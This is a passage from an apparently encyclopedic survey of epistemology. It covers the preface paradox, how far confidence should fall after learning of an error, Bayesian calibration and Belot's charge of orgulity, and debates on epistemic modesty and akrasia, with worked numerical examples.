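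In *The Paradox of the Preface* (1986), which shares its title with Makinson's paper, Pollock compared the author's mistake to the gambler's fallacy. Before six tosses of a fair coin, the chance of at least one tail is 63/64. After five heads it is 1/2, so a gambler who still relies on 63/64 will be too confident of a tail. Pollock later built his rules into a reasoning program called OSCAR. Given a version of the paradox with three claims, OSCAR accepted all three and rejected the statement that one was false.

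But the gambler has watched the coin land heads five times, whereas nobody has confirmed 298 of Edith's claims, which she merely believes. She could have used Pollock's reasoning to conclude that each of her earlier books contained no errors, and she would have been wrong every time.

Doerpmund (2013), in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, shows that the reasoning also defeats beliefs unrelated to books. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and one draw in a hundred has no winner. Before the draw, there is a 99 per cent chance that some ticket will win. Given that all but one of the tickets have lost, the chance of a winner is only about 1 in 10,000, because a draw with no winner is far more likely than a win for the remaining ticket. On Pollock's rule, a ticket holder should conclude that nobody will win. The same reasoning applies to almost any probable claim. If a bus will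 very probably come within the next hour, it still almost certainly won't come in any particular one of the 3,600 seconds, so a traveller could conclude that it won't come at all.

Pollock's solution is also unavailable to anyone who is certain that there is an error. If Edith is certain, then if 298 of her claims were true, the last would have to be false, just as in a fair lottery. She would then lose all 299 beliefs to collective defeat, as she does under the AGM theory when they rank equally.

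### How far confidence should fall

Credences give a more moderate answer. If any claim on Edith's list is false, the archivist's statement is true. So when she becomes certain of his statement, the laws of probability give a simple rule for her doubt about each claim:

new doubt = old doubt ÷ her earlier credence that the list contained an error.

As before, her claims are independent and she begins with a credence of 0.99 in each.

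| Claims on the list | Earlier credence that at least one is false | New credence in each claim |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.663 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.895 |
| 23 | 0.206 | 0.952 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.984 |
| 299 | 0.950 | 0.989 |

With three claims, an error is a surprise, and learning that there is one raises her doubt about each claim from 1 per cent to about 34 per cent. With 299 claims, she already expected an error, so learning that there is one changes her doubt very little. At her threshold of 0.95, she should give up all the claims if there are 22 or fewer, and keep believing them all if there are more. Collective defeat and the AGM theory with equal rankings therefore give the right result for her short book, but a badly wrong one for a long book.

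The AGM theory also goes wrong when one claim ranks lowest. Suppose Edith's credence that the mayor was a brewer is 0.96, her credence in each other claim is 0.99, and entrenchment follows confidence. In the three-claim book, the archivist's news should lower her credence about the mayor to 0.32 and her credence in each of the other two claims to 0.83. The claim about the mayor is now the most likely to be false, though it would be hasty to conclude that he wasn't a brewer. In a book with 298 other claims, her credence about him should stay at about 0.96, but the AGM theory would still have her conclude that he wasn't a brewer.

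The rule for dividing doubts holds even if the claims are not independent, but dependence affects how surprising an error is. Suppose Edith copied all 299 claims from three registers, and each register has a 1 per cent chance of being a forgery in which every entry is false. Her credence in each claim is still 0.99, but her credence that the list contains an error is now only 0.03. If she learns that it does, her credence in every claim should fall to 0.66, just as if she had made only three claims. She therefore needs to consider how many separate ways she could have gone wrong before dismissing the news as one slip among hundreds.

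### Searching for the error

Modesty may give Ruth a reason to check some of her beliefs even when it gives her no reason to drop any particular one. Williams holds that the modest belief motivates a person to re-examine her beliefs for falsehoods, but can do so only if she recognises that they are inconsistent. That condition seems too strong, because with 100 claims Edith's beliefs are still consistent, but she already has a good reason to reread her proofs.

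If she knows that some claim is false, she can also learn that a particular claim is false by checking the others. Suppose the archivist has told her that there is an error among her 299 claims, and she confirms them one at a time. Each claim that passes slightly lowers her credence in the rest. When 22 are left, her credence in each drops just below 0.95, and she stops believing them. If 298 pass, she knows that the last one is false.

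Ruth can't check all her beliefs, so she has to choose which ones to examine. The modest belief doesn't help her choose, because it multiplies all her doubts by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. *How to Find Your False Beliefs (Without Creating a Paradox)*, by Travis M. and Greenberg, lists ten signs that a belief is more likely than usual to be false. For example, many knowledgeable people disagree with it, its holder benefits from believing it, she acquired it without weighing any evidence, or her argument for it is long and complicated. None of these signs shows that a belief is false, but they give her somewhere to start. She should also consider the consequences of a mistake, since being wrong about which tablets are painkillers could harm her, while being wrong about Tirana would probably only embarrass her.

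The first error Edith finds may point to others. Morales Carbonell, in *Mistakes as revealing and as manifestations of competence*, develops the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that a mistake can reveal which other beliefs need revising. He distinguishes policies for detecting errors from policies for repairing them, and adds that people can prepare for repairs. If Edith has recorded a source for every claim and then finds that she misread a clerk's 7 as a 1, she can check the other dates she took from that clerk. Without those notes, she could correct only the one date.

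### After one error comes to light

It isn't obvious whether Edith should be less modest after correcting a mistake. She has removed an error, but she has also learned that she makes them. Whether she should still expect an error in the corrected list depends on why she expected one in the original.

If the archivist had told her that there was exactly one error, correcting it would leave her with a perfect list. If she knew instead that each claim independently had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, correcting one of the 299 claims would barely lower the chance that the list contained an error, because the other 298 would be as doubtful as before.

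An author usually doesn't know her own error rate. Suppose Edith thinks hers is equally likely to be one claim in 100 or one in 1,000. She checks claims at random, notices every mistake and corrects it properly.

| Result of checking | Chance that her error rate is 1 in 100 | Chance of an error among the unchecked claims |
|---|---|---|
| She hasn't checked any | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| She checks one claim and it is false | 0.91 | 0.89 |
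| She checks 100 and one is false | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| She checks 200 and one is false | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| She checks 100 and none is false | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Finding a mistake can make an author more or less modest about the rest of her book, depending on how many claims she checked first. If the first claim she checks is false, she has strong evidence that she is careless, and an error in the rest of the book becomes much more likely. If she finds only one mistake in 200 claims, the evidence of carelessness is weaker and fewer claims are left to check, so she should be less modest than when she started.

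### Whether the belief is idle

Many reasonable beliefs leave all of a person's other beliefs in place. Ruth could learn that it is raining in Lima without changing her mind about anything else. So a critic who objects that Edith's belief that something in the book is wrong has no effect on what she believes about the bridge, the mill and the mayor has not shown that anything is wrong with it.

Modesty also affects decisions that depend on many claims at once. Suppose a museum wants to cast all 299 of Edith's claims in bronze, on a panel that a single mistake would ruin. If she considered the claims one by one, she would find each safe to use. But her belief that at least one is false is a reason to delay the casting until somebody has checked them all.

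The critic can reply that Edith's credences already contain this warning. They imply that the panel will probably contain a mistake, and her small doubt about each claim is a reason to check it. For a reasoner with accurate credences, then, the modest belief is only a convenient summary of them.

Ruth doesn't start with such credences. Her beliefs about Tirana and the farm just seem true to her, as her belief about the hay fever tablets did when she was fifty, and she doesn't notice a one-in-a-thousand doubt about either. She learns how large her doubts should be mainly from how often beliefs that seemed equally secure have turned out to be false. The same record supports her modesty, so she can form the modest belief first and the small doubts about particular beliefs afterwards.

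## Doubting one's own way of learning

Ruth uses her past mistakes to judge how much to doubt her present beliefs, but she could also be wrong about how to learn from those mistakes. Someone can be modest about her beliefs without being modest about the method that produced them. Suppose Edith has a credence of 0.99 in each of many claims and is certain that 1% of them are false. She expects many errors but has complete confidence in how she sets her credences.

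Philosophers and statisticians have mostly studied this kind of confidence in Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of credences, called a prior, that covers everything she might observe. When she learns something, her new credence in each claim is the credence she previously gave it on the supposition that what she learned was true.

### A forecaster who cannot doubt her calibration

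In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid imagines a forecaster who announces each evening her credence that it will rain the next day. She is well calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days to which she gives a 30 per cent chance, and likewise for every other figure. Dawid proved that if she is a Bayesian learner and sees each day's weather before making the next forecast, she must have a credence of 1 that she will be well calibrated in the long run.

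The theorem also covers stricter tests. A critic could count only Mondays, or only days that follow a wet day. As long as the critic decides whether to count each day before seeing its weather, and never runs out of days to count, the forecaster is certain that the gap between her average forecast and the proportion of wet days will shrink to zero. This is because each forecast already takes account of everything she knows, including how her earlier forecasts turned out, so she expects tomorrow's error to be zero on average, whatever her past errors. The average of many such errors shrinks towards zero, as a gambler's average winnings do in a long series of small, fair bets.

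Suppose that each evening she also names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum is as likely as not to exceed. She then expects the results to look like tosses of a fair coin, and her credence that the maximum will exceed her figure on at least 80 of the next 100 days is less than one in a billion. If this happens, it seems sensible for her to raise her figures. But her prior already determines what figure she should name after such a run, and according to that prior, the next day's maximum is again as likely as not to exceed it. Dawid concludes that a forecaster who recalibrates is incoherent, because she departs from her original credences.

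This result shook Dawid's confidence in the Bayesian account of rationality. No realistic forecaster is so sure of herself, and he thinks nobody should assign zero credence to a possibility worth taking seriously. He suggests that she treat her credences as a hospital treats a diagnostic program, relying on them while they work and replacing them when they clearly fail. He admits that this is incoherent and might not improve her forecasts. Dawid also doubted that any prior could be well calibrated whatever happened, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none could.

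Joseph Kadane, who commented on the paper in the same journal, was less troubled. He pointed out that nobody could really say in advance how she would respond to every possible discovery, and that no finite run of bad forecasts determines what happens in the infinite long run. So even after an unexpectedly bad year, a forecaster can coherently remain certain that she will be well calibrated in the end.

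A forecaster can also allow for faults in her method from the start. In the previous section, Edith gave equal credence to two error rates for her research and revised those credences using the results of her checks. She could therefore coherently change her mind about how reliable her research was. But she had no doubts about how to weigh those results, and Dawid's theorem still applies to her credences as a whole.

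### Belot's charge of orgulity

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that results like Dawid's make arrogance compulsory. In his main example, a learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it has a certain property, such as being periodic (repeating the same block forever). No finite number of digits settles this. She succeeds if her credence that the sequence is periodic eventually stays at or above one half when it is, or below one half when it isn't. Whatever her prior, she must have credence 1 that she will succeed.

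Belot calls a learner open-minded if, whatever she has seen so far, some further digits would bring her credence to one half or more and others would bring it below one half. He shows how to keep any open-minded learner changing her mind forever. Suppose a learner starts with a credence of 0.5 that the digits come from a fair coin, which would almost certainly not produce a periodic sequence, and divides the other 0.5 among the periodic sequences. She gives 0.45 to 0000… and gives each later sequence on her list a tenth as much as the one before.

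1. Show her three 0s. A fair coin had only a 1 in 8 chance of producing these, so her credence that the sequence is periodic rises to about 0.88.
2. Show her a 1, which rules out 0000…, and then whichever digit rules out the most probable periodic sequence that is left. Her credence falls to 0.24 or lower.
3. Pick any periodic sequence that fits the digits so far and continue with its digits. The chance that a coin would produce the whole string halves each time, so her credence eventually rises above one half again.
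4. Carry on in the same way forever.

Belot uses topology to describe how common such failures are. Suppose two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a sequence. The first wants the finished sequence to belong to a certain set, and the second wants to keep it out. If the second player has a strategy that always wins, mathematicians call the set meagre, and Belot counts it as negligibly small. The set of sequences on which an open-minded learner succeeds is meagre, because the second player can always add digits that push the learner's credence above one half and then below it. In this sense the learner fails on typical sequences, although she is certain that she won't fail.

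Belot objects that she can see how hard the problem is but isn't allowed to give any credence to the possibility that she will fail to solve it. He doesn't blame her for the failure itself, since methods that don't use probabilities fail in the same way.

A learner who was certain from the start that the digits came from coin tosses would fail only on periodic sequences, which are far fewer. But Belot doesn't think rationality could require a closed mind. Suppose an astronomer records, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet. She may think the moon's motion is probably chaotic and the record therefore not periodic, but she shouldn't have to treat any finite stretch of the record as permanently settling the question.

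A weather forecaster wouldn't avoid this problem by being closed-minded either. In *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), Belot shows that calibration is also rare in the topological sense. For any forecaster, there are sequences in which it snows whenever she gives snow a chance below one half and doesn't snow otherwise. In the game, the opponent can continue this pattern for long enough on each turn to ruin her calibration.

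### Replies to Belot

One reply is that topology is a poor guide to what anyone should expect. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues argue that Belot's topological standards are self-defeating because they require extreme credences of their own. In the two-player game, the opponent can always add a long block of 1s and then an even longer block of 0s, so that the proportion of 1s never settles. Sequences in which it settles are therefore meagre, and someone who expected only "typical" sequences would be certain that the proportion of heads in a series of coin tosses would never settle. Cisewski and colleagues propose instead that modest scientists are those whose disagreements respond to new facts.

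This is a good reason not to worry that failure is typical in Belot's sense, but it doesn't explain why a learner should be so immodest as to be *certain* of success.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, answers the charge of certainty by pointing out that the theorems Belot relies on assume countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians reject this rule and require only that probabilities add up for finite lists. Elga argues that these Bayesians may be as humble as they like about whether their opinions will converge on the truth.

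In a simple case, a machine prints a 0 or a 1 each day, and a learner has a credence of 0.5 that it will print only 0s. If her credences are countably additive, she must divide the other 0.5 among the days on which the first 1 might appear. As the 0s continue, she rules out more of these days, and her credence that the machine will print only 0s approaches 1.

Now suppose she divides only 0.25 among particular days, with 1/8 for the first day, 1/16 for the second and so on. She keeps the other 0.25 for the possibility that a 1 will appear some day, but assigns none of it to any particular day. Seeing more 0s never eliminates any of this 0.25, so her credence that there will never be a 1 approaches only 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. She can work this out in advance, so she has a credence of 0.5 that the machine will print only 0s and that she will never become confident of it.

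Elga's reply works for anyone willing to give up countable additivity, but the resulting credences are odd. As in the infinite lottery described earlier, the learner has substantial credence that something will happen on some day, but zero credence that it will happen on any particular day. Giving up countable additivity also doesn't guarantee that a learner will be humble. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, show that some priors that violate countable additivity still guarantee a strong form of convergence. They also disprove a 2021 theorem that was supposed to identify exactly which priors do so.

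Weatherson (2015) accepts Belot's argument against learners with precise credences but denies that it extends neatly to learners with imprecise ones, whose state of mind corresponds to a set of priors. A remark of Belot's suggests how imprecision could help. If a prior fails on only a countable set of sequences, there is another, almost identical prior that gives some credence to those sequences. A learner whose state of mind included both priors would not be certain that the original would succeed.

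Even a precise learner can be modest about her current opinions. After three 0s, Belot's learner still has a credence of about 0.12 that she is wrong to lean towards "periodic". She is certain only about where her opinions will end up. That certainty is strange, but it has little effect on what she should think or do in the short term.

### Not knowing which opinions are rational

Unlike Bayesian learners, people often don't know exactly what their evidence supports. In *Modest epistemology*, Dorst (2019) calls a person "modest" if she is unsure whether she is thinking rationally, and argues that it is often rational to be unsure. His framework specifies the facts and the rational credences in each of a set of possible situations. In this framework, a person is modest if her evidence leaves open which credences are rational.

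Suppose Edith is trying to read a faded entry that gives the mayor's trade as either "brewer" or "baker". If the word is "brewer", the marks on the page support a credence of 0.8 that he was a brewer. If it is "baker", they support a credence of only 0.3. She can't be certain which word it is, so she can't be certain which credence is rational.

| What the entry says | Rational credence that he was a brewer | Rational estimate of what that credence should be |
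|---|---|---|
| Brewer | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Baker | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The last column is a weighted average. If the entry is "brewer", Edith should be 0.8 confident that the rational credence is 0.8 and 0.2 confident that it is 0.3, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. So her credence should be 0.8, even though her estimate of the rational credence should be lower.

This is a mild form of epistemic akrasia, which in its full form means believing something while believing that it is irrational for one to believe it. The name comes from the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement. Dorst argues that whenever modesty is rational, so is akrasia. In Edith's case this is easy to check. Let *a* be the rational credence if the entry says "brewer", and *b* the rational credence if it says "baker". To avoid akrasia when it says "brewer", she would need

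*a* = *a* × *a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*.

If *a* is less than 1, this is true only when *a* = *b*. But then the same credence would be rational whatever was in the entry, so she would have no doubt about which one was rational.

### When to want more evidence

If Edith can't be sure what her evidence supports, she may wonder why she should consult it. Dorst answers with a principle he calls Trust, a precise version of the truism that what the evidence supports is probably true. In its simplest form, Trust requires that if you learned only that the rational credence in a claim was at least a certain figure, your own credence in it should be at least that figure. Edith satisfies this. If an expert told her that the rational credence in "brewer" was at least 0.8, she could conclude that the entry said "brewer".

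Dorst proves that people should always prefer to respond rationally to their evidence only if Trust holds, and that in a wide range of cases Trust is also sufficient. Suppose Edith is deciding whether to print a museum label saying that the mayor was a brewer. A correct label scores 1, a wrong one scores -1, and no label scores 0. Before she studies the entry, her credence in "brewer" is 0.6, so printing the label has an expected score of 0.2. If she studies the entry and responds rationally, she will print the label if the entry says "brewer" and leave it out if the entry says "baker", which gives an expected score of 0.6.

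She can't treat her credence of 0.8 as proof that the entry says "brewer", because she isn't certain that she has responded rationally. If there is some chance that she will swap the two responses, her expected score is 0.6 minus that chance, so she should still study the entry if the chance is below 0.4. Above 0.4, she would do better to leave it alone or ask someone else to read it.

Trust fails in a case that Sophie Horowitz adapted from Timothy Williamson and that Christensen discusses in *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* (2021). You throw a dart at a board with an invisible grid, and it lands on a point where two lines cross. By looking, you can narrow its position to five points, the one where it landed and the four next to it, and you should give each a credence of 0.2. So if the dart has landed at point *p*, you should be 0.8 confident that it is in the ring of four points around *p*.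 But this credence is rational only when the dart is at *p*, so if you learned that it was rational, you would know that the dart was not in the ring.

In such a case, a person can have good reason not to look. Suppose you must bet at even odds on whether the dart lands in the ring around *p*. If you look first, you will bet on the ring only when the dart is at *p*, and you will lose. When the dart is in the ring, you will be only 0.2 confident that it is, so you will bet against the ring and lose. If you decide in advance to bet against the ring, you will lose only when the dart lands in it. Looking never helps you with this bet, and it makes you lose when the dart is at *p*.

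So a reasoner that doubts itself should still want free evidence when Trust holds and the reasoner is likely enough to respond rationally. Unlike a reasoner without such doubts, it can expect the evidence to shift its opinion on average. Suppose the rational credence after reading "baker" were 0.4 instead of 0.3. Edith could then foresee that studying the entry would raise her credence from 0.6 to an average of 0.64, but her expected score from the label would be the same as with 0.3, so she should still study it. Dorst proves that such a predictable shift can be rational whenever modesty can. He suggests that it may explain some of what psychologists call confirmation bias, the tendency to gather and interpret evidence in ways that strengthen one's existing beliefs.

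### Principles that cast doubt on themselves

David Christensen, who defended inconsistent beliefs in his 2004 book, has also long argued that rational confidence should reflect evidence of one's own fallibility. *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (Christensen 2026) calls this principle Modest Believing. Philosophers have plenty of such evidence. In a 2020 survey of their opinions on 100 questions, a philosopher could expect to disagree with a randomly chosen colleague on about half. Anyone who is confident of being right on most of the questions must believe she is very lucky or exceptionally talented.

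But Modest Believing is itself a controversial philosophical claim, so it seems to imply that its supporters should not be confident of it. Christensen's 2021 paper gives a numerical example. Alma is 0.9 confident that the mind is physical. She meets Bento, an equally able philosopher who disagrees, and lowers her credence to 0.5, as her theory of disagreement requires. Bento then tells her that he also rejects that theory and thinks people should ignore such disagreements, so she lowers her credence in her theory to 0.5 as well. A credence of 0.5 that the mind is physical is rational if her theory is right, but she should have stayed at 0.9 if Bento's is. Her estimate of the rational credence is therefore 0.7, but her theory still requires 0.5.

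Critics conclude that a principle that can lead to this must be false. As Christensen points out, Alma can follow her theory without contradicting herself, but she has to hold credences that she thinks may well be irrational. The objection therefore depends on the assumption that akrasia is always irrational. It would also threaten many other views, including the view that people should be less confident of complicated claims when they are drunk or exhausted.

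Adam Elga suggested in 2010 that a principle about disagreement should not apply to itself, so that its supporters could stay confident in it whatever the experts said. Christensen finds this hard to reconcile with the reasons for being modest. Philosophers develop theories of rationality with the same kind of thinking they use for other controversial questions, and there is no reason to believe they are more reliable about rationality.

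Elga's proposal drew on a 1971 argument by David Lewis that nobody can fully trust a method that rates another method as more accurate. Lewis compared such a method to a consumer magazine that recommends a rival magazine over itself. In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust offers a jury of 99 people as a counterexample. If each juror has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority has about a 98 per cent chance of being right. Every juror can see that the majority is more reliable than she is. But to work out its verdict herself, she would have to apply 99 different standards to the evidence, which would take more than eight hours at five minutes each. The majority is also reliable only because the jurors keep using their own standards.

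### Whether akrasia can be rational

In *Epistemic Akrasia*, Christensen describes Chitra, a student whose professors have convinced her that only deductive reasoning makes a belief rational. The professors agree that predictions from past experience are usually accurate, but deny that such predictions are rational. Chitra has bought a sandwich and is confident that it will nourish her, as all her previous sandwiches have. She also believes, on her professors' authority, that this confidence is irrational. It would be absurd for her to start worrying about the sandwich.

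At the time, Christensen explained such cases by saying that Chitra expects rational beliefs to differ from accurate ones, and would rather be accurate than rational. In the 2026 paper he argues that this explanation isn't general enough, because a person can also be modest about what accuracy is.

Armod, a beginner in philosophy, has a credence of 0.75 in the majority view about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. If he ignored the experts who disagree, his credence would be 0.95. More advanced students persuade him that rational people trust their own minds and ignore evidence that they are fallible, so he now thinks 0.95 would be the rational credence. They also persuade him that the inaccuracy of a credence is its distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Most philosophers working on this subject use the square of the distance instead. The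 choice of measure affects what Armod should expect, given his credence of 0.75.

| Possible credence | Expected distance from the truth | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 0.95 | 0.275 | 0.2275 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.2500 |

If Armod measures inaccuracy by squared distance, he will expect his own credence to be the most accurate of the three. If he uses plain distance, as his friends do, he will expect 0.95 to be more accurate, so he can't defend his credence of 0.75 by saying that he would rather be right than rational. Christensen still thinks the credence is rational. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time should have a credence of 0.6 in heads, even if he measures inaccuracy by plain distance and therefore expects a credence of 1 to be more accurate.

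In his new explanation, which doesn't need any theory of accuracy, Christensen asks why akrasia is usually irrational. Anya, a hospital doctor from his earlier paper, has been awake for 30 hours and has often miscalculated doses when tired. If someone reminds her of this, she should be less confident of the dose she has just worked out. This evidence suggests that her confidence is irrational, but it also suggests that the dose may be wrong, and she would have to take it seriously even if she had no concept of rationality. Armod, by contrast, has learned only that his credence doesn't reflect unshakeable trust in his own mind, which has no bearing on Newcomb's problem.

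A critic may say that Armod's friends have such a strange idea of rationality that they are not talking about rationality at all. Christensen replies that people can disagree deeply about rationality without changing the subject, and that some philosophers now argue that moral considerations affect what it is rational to believe.

### The case against rational akrasia

One common argument against the rationality of akrasia appeals to Moore's paradox. "The mayor was a brewer, but it is irrational for me to believe that" sounds nearly as bad as "The mayor was a brewer, but I don't believe it". Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*, reply that asserting something may require more than believing it, and that a person who has two beliefs need not believe their conjunction. They also give examples in which akrasia seems harmless. In one, someone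 has a credence of 0.79 that the Yankees will reach the World Series, and knows that this credence is rational. Her only mistake is thinking that the threshold for belief is 0.75, when it is really 0.8. She therefore thinks she ought to believe that the Yankees will reach the World Series, but she doesn't believe it.

Grajner and Schmidt, in *Defending the Enkratic Requirement*, accept that the comparison with Moore's paradox proves little, because the two akratic beliefs don't contradict each other, and they try to find a real contradiction. In their view, a person who believes something *on the basis of* evidence must appreciate that the evidence supports it. Otherwise she would be like someone who draws random conclusions from what she knows and happens to reach one that follows. They argue that anyone who appreciates this support also believes that it exists, at least dispositionally.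 So if she also believes that her evidence does not support her belief, her beliefs about her evidence explicitly contradict each other.

This argument is persuasive for some cases. If Edith believed that the mayor was a brewer because of the faded entry, and also believed that the entry was no reason to think so, she would be hard to make sense of. The argument is less persuasive for Chitra. She believes that her past sandwiches are a reliable guide to this one, and denies only that such a guide makes a belief rational. She contradicts herself only if "support" means the same thing in both thoughts. Grajner and Schmidt also limit their argument to outright belief, so it doesn't apply to Edith's credence of 0.8 or Armod's 0.75.

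A more radical defence, which Christensen attributes to Michael Titelbaum, is that nobody can rationally hold a false belief about what rationality requires. On this view, everyone can discover the requirements of rationality by reflection, which gives them a justification too strong for any experience to overturn. Chitra would therefore have been irrational already when she believed her professors.

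Titelbaum applies the same idea to logic, where it faces a serious objection. Christensen imagines Berto, who has watched videos of himself confidently giving wrong answers to logic problems under the influence of a drug. The drug makes people judge almost all valid arguments invalid, and almost all invalid ones valid, while feeling clear-headed. Researchers give Berto fake pills that he believes are the same drug, and he correctly sees that an argument is valid. Titelbaum's view seems to imply that he should remain confident that it is valid. But Berto has excellent evidence that his judgement is nearly always wrong in these circumstances, and if he ignored it, he would be making the same mistake Anya makes if she trusts her arithmetic when tired.

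Ruth doesn't need to settle this dispute to doubt the way she forms her beliefs. Daoust describes two people who take the same test and learn that one scored 80 per cent and the other 90. The person with the lower score has good evidence that the other's standards are better. But she doesn't know what the other person answered, so she has no reason to think that any particular answer of hers is wrong. Similarly, Ruth can believe that some of her beliefs are irrational. She would be akratic only if she could say which ones and still kept them.
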